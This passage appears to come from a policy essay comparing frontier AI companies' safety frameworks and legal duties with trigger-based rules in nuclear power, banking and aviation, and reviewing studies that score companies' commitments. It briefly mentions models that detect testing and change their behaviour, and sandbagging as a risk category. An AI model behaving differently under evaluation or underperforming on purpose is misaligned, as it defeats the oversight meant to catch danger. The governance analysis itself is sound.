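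But securities law protects investors rather than the people a model might harm. A company that told its shareholders it was abandoning an expensive safeguard would not have deceived them, and some might support the decision. Courts also tend to dismiss claims about general statements such as "safety is our highest priority", because they doubt that a reasonable investor would rely on them. A company that describes its safeguards to investors exactly therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that offers only general reassurance.

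### Whether penalties reward vague drafting

SB 53 creates a similar incentive. If the law punishes a company only for breaking what it wrote, the easiest way to comply is to write very little. A company that writes "We will test every new model before release" risks a penalty whenever it misses a test, while one that writes "We consider appropriate testing" faces almost no risk.

Gallagher's main evidence is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published this framework to comply with it instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. In Gallagher's account, the new document is much less detailed and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Because the detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, only the vague ones became legal duties.

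The timing fits the argument, but a company can have other reasons for keeping two documents. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers much larger catastrophes. A company whose own threshold is higher than SB 53's needs to write something more to comply with California's law. OpenAI also keeps its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its voluntary one, but that does not show that it wrote the legal one to be weak.

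Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 because its competitors would not stop. That explains the change better than fear of penalties does. If the Responsible Scaling Policy was already outside the law, as Gallagher says, SB 53 gave Anthropic no reason to weaken it.

Keeping two documents may not fully protect a company. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and a detailed voluntary policy seems to fit that definition. An attorney general could argue that the company has two frameworks and must follow both. The company would reply that the law requires one and that it has published one for that purpose. Even if the company won, the ban on misleading statements would still apply to the voluntary policy, because the ban covers anything the company says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

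This argument doesn't depend much on the size of the penalty. A $1 million penalty may be too small to stop a company from breaking a promise that would cost billions to keep, but it can still be enough to make the company reword the promise, because choosing a vaguer verb costs almost nothing.

These laws limit a company's freedom to decide what its framework covers. California requires a framework to address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. A company that left out any of them, such as thresholds, could be penalized for failing to publish a "compliant document".

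The two states differ in how much detail they require from a framework. California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject, and a sentence saying that it sets thresholds case by case might be enough. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" the same subjects, and its act lets a state office make rules to implement that requirement. Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general make rules on the law's key definitions, but the final version replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York is therefore better placed to reject a vague framework. Carnegie's report includes the level of detail required in frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law.

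Audits alone would not solve this problem. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because it designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. Illinois's auditors must also assess a company's internal controls, which could expose a framework that nobody had the authority to carry out, but they have no independent standard for how safe a model should be.

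To fill that gap, Gallagher points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop technical methods for achieving them. The EU's approach gives companies less reason to write vague frameworks than California's does, because a provider with an empty framework still has to reduce the risks of its models. But the AI Office may have to prove that a company's safeguards were inadequate, which is much harder than showing that the company skipped a test it had promised to run.

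## Rules with triggers and penalties in nuclear power, banking and aviation

Regulators of reactors, banks and aircraft often don't have to prove that an operator's safeguards were inadequate, because their rules name an event and oblige somebody to act when it happens. The reactor rule closely resembles the AI companies' promises to pause, since it also amounts to "if this condition fails, stop". The table codes one American provision from each sector, taken from eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* and eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

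| Component | Nuclear power | Banking | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The reactor's licensee | The bank's federal regulator | Anyone who operates the aircraft |
| Deontic | "shall" | "shall" | Implicit "must not" |
| Aim | Shut down the reactor or follow a permitted remedy | Appoint a receiver or conservator to take over the bank, or take a better action that the deposit insurer agrees to | Operate the aircraft |
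| Condition | When the plant does not meet a limiting condition for operation, until it can | Within 90 days of the bank becoming "critically undercapitalized" | The aircraft does not meet an applicable safety directive |
| Or else | In other provisions: fines or loss of the licence | None for the regulator | In other provisions: fines or loss of certificates |

A coder who read only these provisions would find no full rules, because the penalties for reactor operators and airlines are elsewhere in the law. Under the aviation provision, which has no "must", anyone who flies a non-compliant aircraft "is in violation". Coders who require an explicit deontic can therefore misread statutes as well as company documents.

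### Shutting down a reactor

A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance that a plant needs to run safely. For example, a plant may need two working backup pumps even though one would be enough in an emergency. The operator proposes these conditions when it applies for a licence, much as AI companies write their own thresholds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then makes them part of the licence, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) lets the NRC add any others it considers necessary. The operator then needs the NRC's approval to change them.

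The operator's staff check whether the plant meets each condition. The licence also sets out the tests and inspections they must carry out, and NRC inspectors work at every plant.

How long a nuclear plant has to respond depends on the fault. When a plant loses a backup system, the NRC usually gives it a fixed period to make repairs before it must move to a safer state. One plant's specifications, in NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, also set a default for circumstances that the individual conditions do not address. Unless the operator corrects the problem, the plant must go to hot shutdown immediately and to cold shutdown within the next 36 hours. In hot shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still very hot. OpenAI's framework had no such default to apply when the company found that it could not reliably measure long-range autonomy.

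The rule allows remedies other than shutdown because shutting down has risks of its own. In one analysis, the NRC compared the risk of shutting down a plant with degraded safety systems to the risk of letting it run. Stopping the reactor can interrupt its water supply, and the plant may then need the equipment that has failed. The data included 39 losses of the water supply in 66 reactor-years, or more than one every two years for each reactor. Anthropic similarly argues that pausing could let the least careful developers set the pace. But a reactor operator has to choose from remedies that the NRC approved in advance, whereas Anthropic decides for itself what to do instead of pausing.

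A stricter rule applies to safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that contain radioactivity. Automatic devices must correct a fault before the reactor exceeds a limit. If the reactor does exceed one, the operator must shut it down and cannot restart it until the NRC authorizes it. By contrast, Anthropic can choose to end its current pause on releases at any time.

Only the NRC can normally excuse an operator from its licence conditions, though the operator may depart from them in an emergency to protect the public. The NRC can fine an operator more than $300,000 a day for each violation, and it can suspend or revoke the licence.

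These powers did not prevent a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Its licence allowed no leakage through the metal that contains the reactor's cooling water and required a shutdown if any occurred. In 2001, after engineers had found cracks at similar plants, NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The NRC instead accepted the company's offer to shut down in mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure.

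The NRC's inspector general attributed the delay largely to a wish to limit the company's costs. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC later proposed a fine of $5.45 million. The licence was worded as strictly as it could be, and the leak had met the condition for a shutdown. The rule failed because nobody had found the leak, and the regulator, which could have made the company look for it, agreed to wait.

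### Closing a failing bank

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to use a power it has. In the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many lost even more money, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which obliges regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. (Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts.)

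The table gives two of the ratios in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The first compares a bank's capital with its assets, and the second does the same but gives more weight to riskier assets. A bank must meet that category's threshold for every ratio to be in either of the top two categories.

| Category | Capital to assets | Capital to risk-weighted assets | Main consequences |
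|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 5% | At least 10% | None |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 4% | At least 8% | Limits on deposits gathered through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | Below 8% | Recovery plan within 45 days, no dividends, limited growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below 6% | Regulator must take at least one further step, such as forcing a sale of shares or dismissing directors |
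| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity (a narrower measure of capital) at or below 2% | Not used | Receiver within 90 days unless the regulator justifies another course |

The duties form a chain like the one for organic farmers:

1. An undercapitalized bank must submit an acceptable recovery plan,
2. or else the regulator must treat it as significantly undercapitalized and take at least one of the further steps.

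Unlike the farming chain, this one does not weaken towards the top, since the regulator's duty is as firm as the bank's.

Banks calculate the ratios themselves in quarterly reports, which examiners check. Filing a report that shows a shortfall counts as receiving notice of it, so a bank can't gain time by waiting for a letter.

Regulators can still delay closing a bank, but the U.S. Code makes delay difficult. The regulator must document why another course would work better and get the FDIC's agreement. The decision to delay lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that begins after 270 days, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a solvent bank that is following its plan, reducing its bad loans, and either profitable or becoming so. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC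 must also each certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must report on how the regulator supervised the bank. This makes someone responsible for examining the regulator's conduct, though the report is not a penalty.

One such regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, got around the system in May 2008 by letting IndyMac, a California savings bank, backdate new capital. IndyMac counted $18 million that its parent company had just paid in as if it had arrived by the end of March. Without that money, its risk-weighted capital ratio would have been 9.98 percent, below the 10 percent it needed to be well capitalized, and it would have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking brokered deposits. IndyMac failed in July, which cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's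 inspector general later exposed the backdating.

A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized when it failed in March 2023. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, but the rules let it leave those losses out when it calculated its regulatory capital, so the bank never reached a trigger.

### Grounding an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that an aircraft, engine or other part has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive sets out the inspections, repairs or limits required of operators, and usually a deadline. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency typically proposes a directive and takes public comments before making it final, but it can move faster if the danger is imminent.

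An operator may propose a different fix or deadline, but the responsible FAA manager must approve it. Some operators may fly an aircraft to a repair facility, and others can ask for a special permit to do so, which the FAA may refuse if the flight would be unsafe.

Two other provisions address problems that have come up with AI. First, a directive still applies to an aircraft after it has been modified. If the modification prevents the required repair, the operator must ask the FAA to approve an alternative. xAI exempted its coding model from its limit on its own authority, and Google relied on existing evaluations when it released a much more capable version of Gemini 3. An airline could not have made either decision alone. Second, a directive can make a manufacturer's repair instructions legally binding, as California's law does with AI frameworks. If the instructions conflict with the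 directive, the operator must follow the directive.

An operator breaks the rule every time it flies a non-compliant aircraft. In 2008 the FAA accused Southwest Airlines of making 59,791 flights with 46 Boeing 737s that had missed required inspections for cracks. After discovering the lapse, Southwest made another 1,451 flights with the same aircraft before inspecting them. An FAA supervisor allowed this, and FAA inspectors who objected took the matter to Congress. Southwest later found cracks in six of the aircraft. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million, or about $122 per flight. That is probably much less than Southwest earned from most of the flights, so counting every flight as a violation did little to deter violations.

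The FAA can also recognise a danger and act promptly but choose too weak a remedy. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed the instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the number of deaths in the two crashes to 346.

### Industry codes with and without sanctions

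The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and safety. For more than a decade, the association did not require independent checks or expel anyone for ignoring the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, comparing each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies with higher emissions were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison cannot fully separate the programme's effects from other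 differences between members and non-members, but it gives little evidence that signing the codes made companies cleaner.

Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed effects. They estimated that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 percent compared with similar plants, but found in a separate study that it reduced accidents. This may be because a company suffers much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from pollution. If so, AI companies may keep promises about securing their own systems better than promises that mainly protect the public.

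The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory body with much stronger powers. It writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. Federal law generally requires firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can close a business. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that the industry does not control, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals and can act against FINRA if it neglects its duties.

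FINRA can miss fraud despite its powers. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business they did not oversee.

### A standards body for frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA that would test frontier models before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry if necessary. The Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator at the time, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

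The plan has since lost its government backing. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The three companies then decided to set up the body themselves, without government oversight, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has announced what enforcement powers it would have.

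The body might also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, according to 李's article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. That could be its most useful function, because an independent reading of the commitments could have settled the dispute over OpenAI's misalignment safeguards before the model's release. But the companies have not decided who can or must join, and they do not expect to assess Meta's models in the first round.

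Unless membership becomes compulsory, the body will resemble early Responsible Care more than FINRA, because a company that disliked a ruling could leave and lose only some reputation. In an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology cites experience in finance and aviation and says that outside testers can find problems but "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement to fix what they find.

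### How AI frameworks compare

AI frameworks most resemble these rules in the attribute and the deontic. "We will" identifies who must act about as clearly as "the licensee shall". The aims differ more, because anyone can see whether a reactor has shut down, while OpenAI's leaders decide whether they have "sufficiently minimized" a risk. The largest differences are in who controls the condition and the "or else".

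| | Nuclear power | Banking | Aviation | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures the trigger? | The operator, using tests set in its licence, with inspectors on site | The bank, with examiners checking | The FAA finds the danger, and operators inspect their aircraft | Usually the company |
| Who can waive the duty? | The NRC | The regulator, with the FDIC's written agreement | The FAA | The company |
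| How long does the actor have? | Often hours or days | 45 days for a plan, 90 for a receiver | The time set in each directive | Rarely stated |
| Who decides when to resume? | The NRC, if the reactor exceeded a safety limit | The regulator, for much of the bank's growth | The operator, once it has complied | The company |
| Who imposes the consequence? | The NRC | The regulator | The FAA | The company, unless a law applies |

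In the failures at Davis-Besse, IndyMac and Southwest, officials allowed the companies more leeway than the rules seemed to permit, which shows that taking control away from the company is not enough. But inspectors general or members of Congress could later compare the officials' decisions with a written duty and the records that the law required. When an AI company excuses itself from a commitment, usually nobody outside the company has the authority to demand the records.

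### Whether AI is too new for such rules

The main objection to this comparison is that the older industries know what to measure. Engineers understand how pressure damages a reactor vessel, and investigators have studied aircraft accidents for generations. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five AI frameworks with international risk management standards, which draw on decades of use in fields such as medical devices and aviation. It finds that the frameworks often do not explain why a company chose a threshold, or how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. A law that copied such a threshold could penalise harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

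Another difficulty Rost raises is that recent models, unlike reactors, can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Rost's comparison also cannot show whether oversight of frontier AI is weak because the institutions are young or because the systems are unusually capable. If capability is the reason, more experience alone may not solve the problem.

But regulators set the banking triggers without waiting for certainty. Congress passed its law in December 1991, and the first version of the rule for national banks, *Prompt Corrective Action* in the Code of Federal Regulations, appeared nine months later. For the most serious category, Congress required only that the trigger be at least 2 percent of assets and no more than 65 percent of the minimum capital requirement. With a 4 percent minimum, regulators could choose anything from 2 to 2.6 percent (0.65 × 4), and they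 chose 2.

Congress also let regulators add measures or, if the other banking agencies agreed, drop existing ones. Regulators revised the triggers in 2013, after the financial crisis. They added a ratio based on common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, and raised one of the requirements for a well-capitalized bank from 6 to 8 percent. eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* contains the current rule for national banks.

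The NRC's predecessor also acted early, adopting the rule on technical specifications in 1968, eleven years after the first large American nuclear power plant opened. The NRC's *Technical Specifications* (1995) amended the rule to add criteria for deciding which equipment needs a limiting condition. One criterion covers equipment that operating experience or a formal risk assessment has shown to be important for safety.

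This only partly answers the objection. In 1991 regulators had long experience of bank failures, and banks already reported their capital in a common format. AI developers have no equivalent measure of how much a model would help someone build a weapon. The banking example shows that a rough trigger can be useful if a regulator revises it, but the trigger has to be based on something measurable.

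The objection is also weaker against some parts of these rules than against others. Setting a safe limit for a model may require years of evidence. It takes much less evidence to require that an outside body consent before a company resumes after a pause, or that every waiver lapse after 90 days unless a named official justifies a new one in writing.

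## Whether stronger wording goes with better conduct

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant's licence was as strict about leaks as it could be, but the plant still ran with one. Coding records what a rule requires on paper. Evidence about conduct is needed to tell whether people follow the rule, and whether companies that make firm commitments behave better than those that only "aim to" do something.

### Rules on paper and rules in use

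Scholars distinguish rules in form, which are written down, from rules in use, which people actually follow. *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* (Cole, 2017) describes three ways a formal law can relate to the rule in use.

Sometimes the law and what people do are nearly identical. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of 35 for the president, and no 30-year-old could plausibly take office. Sometimes a social norm modifies the law. American drivers commonly go about five miles per hour over the speed limit because they expect the police to ignore it, so predicting their speed requires knowing both the limit and the norm. Sometimes the law has no visible connection with what people do. In Shasta County, California, the law determined whether ranchers or their neighbours had to pay for fences to control cattle. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that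 almost nobody there, including local lawyers, knew the law, and that people shared the cost because they thought good neighbours should.

Cole treats the three as ranges on a continuum and says that only more case studies can show how common each one is. AI companies' commitments could fall anywhere on that continuum. Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 resemble driving slightly over the speed limit, except that Anthropic reported the lateness itself. xAI's limit on dishonesty seems to have had less influence on what the company released. A working rule is a pattern of behaviour over time, so neither episode is enough to establish one.

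To find the working rule, researchers usually have to ask people. Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, advises listening to how people explain their choices. Engineers describe a strategy if they say that testing before a release is the best way to avoid embarrassment, and a norm if they say that they must test. A written statement matters to this kind of research only if the people it covers know it and use it. Outsiders can rarely interview the staff who prepare a model for release, so most studies of AI companies rely on what the companies publish.

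### Sixteen companies and one text

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked companies' conduct against the 2023 White House commitments, which sixteen had signed by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text's wording. They then looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024.

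Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement. Wang and colleagues say ambiguity in the commitments was a core source of the disagreement.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was just over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

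Because the companies signed nearly the same text, its wording can't explain the gap between OpenAI and Apple. Other differences between the companies predict the scores better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the early signatories' business practices. If so, some high-scoring companies may have promised to do what they were already doing.

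### Whether clearer commitments were better kept

Comparing promises with one another is a better test of wording than comparing companies. The table uses the indicator wording and scores from Wang and colleagues' appendices.

| Undertaking | Wording | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum on safety standards | "commit to establish or join" | 16 |
| Report what a model can do | "Publicly report" | 16 |
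| Report significant limitations | Reports "should include" | 12 |
| Advance AI safety research | "commit generally to" | 12 |
| Protect children | "commit generally to" | 11 |
| Report safety evaluations | Reports "should include" | 5 |
| Share risk information with governments | "Work toward" | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | "commit generally to" | 2 |
| Run an insider threat programme | Protecting weights "includes" it | 1 |
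| Help citizens understand AI | "commit to" | 0 |

The strength of the wording is barely related to how well companies kept these promises. The two promises that use a plain "commit to" are at the top and bottom of the table. Twelve companies reported their models' limitations and only five reported safety evaluations, although the same "should" covers both. The burden on the company seems to matter more. Reporting what a model can do helps to sell it, and every company met the forum indicator by joining the same government-run consortium.

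More specific promises did not do better either. Eleven companies got credit for protecting children, which could mean almost anything, while one got credit for an insider threat programme, which is fairly definite. These figures can't establish whether companies keep vague promises more or less often than clear ones, because the researchers had to decide what each vague promise required.

The scoring was often lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In other cases the indicator was stricter than the promise, so a zero does not always mean that a company broke its promise. Companies undertook only to "work toward" sharing information with governments, but to earn the point they had to share something that was not already public.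 A company that tried and failed to do so would have scored zero despite keeping its promise. Similarly, the commitment to support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer is only an aspiration, but only nine companies got credit for it.

A zero can also mean that a company said nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights well but kept the details from potential thieves would score the same as one that left them unprotected. Some of the gap between weight security and public reporting may therefore reflect differences in disclosure rather than conduct.

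The way the scoring treats conditions also distorts the results. Watermarking, which marks audio and images as made by AI, had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92 percent. Many companies passed only because they had no models that produced audio or images. In the grammar's terms, the condition for their duty had not been met, so they had neither kept nor broken it. Among the eight companies with such models, the average was 84 percent. Weight security had the opposite problem, since a company with few models of its own to protect could score zero.

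### A rubric of content and a grammar of obligation

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks, not their conduct. They rated each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

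This kind of rubric is used to check whether a framework covers the subjects that good risk management requires, while the grammar is used to identify who has to do what, and with what consequence. The same clause can therefore rate very differently under each. OpenAI scored 63 percent, the highest of the twelve, for how it classifies known risks, partly because it divides the risk from autonomous models into categories such as long-range autonomy and sandbagging. Under the grammar, these categories are only definitions, which OpenAI could not breach.

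Strong wording can also go with a low rubric score. The invented commitment "The safety team must meet every Monday, or else the regulator will fine the company" would be a full rule if a regulator enforced it. But it would score almost nothing on a rubric, because a team can meet every week without reducing any risk.

The methods overlap in one respect, since Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will". This helps explain why Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, a separate assessment that also considered evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5, despite Meta's firmer wording.

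Eight companies appear in both the White House study and the framework study, which allows a rough comparison between conduct and documents.

| Company | Score on the White House commitments | Score for its framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

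The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. Companies with fuller frameworks tended to score better on conduct. But the frameworks can't have caused all of this correlation, because the White House study stopped collecting evidence in December 2024 and the version of Anthropic's framework in the table dates from May 2025. A company with more money and more safety staff can write a better framework and publish more evidence, and publishing raises scores in both studies.

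Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores are weak evidence of what companies do in practice. A company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

### How a norm can work without a penalty

Almost none of the commitments in either study carried a penalty, and companies still kept some of them. Crawford and Ostrom allowed for this when they applied the grammar to situations where each person does better by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats. Their delta parameters stand for what people gain by obeying a norm (δo) and lose by breaking it (δb), apart from any fine. Ostrom writes the total as Δ = δo + δb. Each part can be internal, such as pride or guilt, and external, such as praise or criticism. The guilt and lost reputation in the formula C < G + R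 + pS belong to δb, and the formula leaves out the rewards for obeying.

Suppose two companies each have a risky model and have promised to delay its release until safeguards are ready. In arbitrary units, each earns 16 if both delay and 12 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 20 and the other earns nothing. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by rushing, so both rush and earn 12 instead of 16.

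Now suppose that each company's leaders gain 1 in pride from keeping their word and lose 2 in guilt from breaking it, whether or not anyone finds out. There are no fines, but if outsiders are watching, a company that delays also gains 1 in praise, and one that rushes also loses 3 in criticism.

| | If the rival delays | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| No norm | Delay 16, rush 20 | Delay 0, rush 12 |
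| Norm, nobody watching | Delay 17, rush 18 | Delay 1, rush 10 |
| Norm, outsiders watching | Delay 18, rush 15 | Delay 2, rush 7 |

Delaying is the better choice in only one of the six cases, when the rival delays and outsiders are watching. The four parameters then add up to 7, more than the 4 a company could gain by rushing alone. In private, pride and guilt add up to only 3, which is not enough.

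Clear wording could improve conduct even without a penalty, because outsiders need to be able to tell whether a company has kept its promise before they can praise or criticize it. This is easier to tell when the promise is to publish a report on time than when it is to reduce a risk. Ostrom cites a study of voting by Stephen Knack that supports the general idea. Knack found that people vote partly because they expect somebody to ask whether they did, and that turnout falls as fewer people live and work among others who would ask.

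*The Grammar of Institutions* goes further and argues that anyone who wants to know why people follow a rule should focus on the delta parameters. Some research that Ostrom cites suggests that fines can weaken people's internal motives, and Bruno Frey speculates that those motives are stronger when people write their own rules. On that view, a framework a company wrote for itself could have an advantage over a law. However, it is individual people who feel guilt and pride, and the staff who wrote the framework may have left or lost influence by the time it becomes expensive to follow.

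People who monitor compliance also need a reason to do it. Ostrom's example is a freelance reporter who earns money by exposing breaches. As companies behave better, such a reporter expects to find fewer breaches and has less reason to keep looking.

### When a rival rushes

Competition can lead a company to break the norm even when everybody is watching. In the right-hand column of the table, a company that delays while its rival rushes gives up 12, and the delta parameters offset only 7 of that. A fine would have to cost the company more than 5 on average to change its choice, so if it had only a one in two chance of having to pay, the fine would have to exceed 10.

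When outsiders are watching, each company in the example does what it expects the other to do, so the two stable outcomes are that both delay or both rush. A sincere company might therefore rush because it doubts that its rival will delay. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of reason for dropping its unilateral commitment to pause.

Norms of this kind can also weaken. Ostrom notes that people who obey a rule while others break it without penalty may come to feel like suckers, and then care less about obeying. A small, stable community may keep a norm for years and lose it when newcomers arrive who don't share it. Frontier AI has such newcomers. Stelling and colleagues point out that the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks.

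The outcome of the example depends on invented numbers, and estimating the real ones would take good evidence about companies' decisions. The argument from norms is more convincing for cheap duties, such as publishing a report, and the argument from competition for expensive ones, such as a long pause. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's pause in some of its training in August 2026, which cost it far more than any likely penalty. But OpenAI had also just had a serious security incident, so its promise may not have been the main reason for the pause.

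### What a fair test would need

Even if companies were found to keep their firmest promises most often, that would not show that the wording made any difference, because companies probably write "we will" most readily about things that are easy or that they already do. To allow for this, a researcher would have to compare duties that are about equally demanding for the company, and code the wording before learning how the company had behaved.

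Revisions offer a better comparison because the duty can stay the same while the wording changes. For example, Google DeepMind changed "will" to "may" in its commitment to update a model's safety case after release. If the company updated its safety cases about as often after the change as before, the stronger verb probably had little effect. If updates became rare, the verb may have mattered, although the company might have changed it because it had already decided to do less.

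Both comparisons need records from inside the company. Illinois's annual audits could start to provide them in 2028. The public version of the audits may be enough to count breaches, but a researcher would also need to know which duties the auditors checked and found the company had met.
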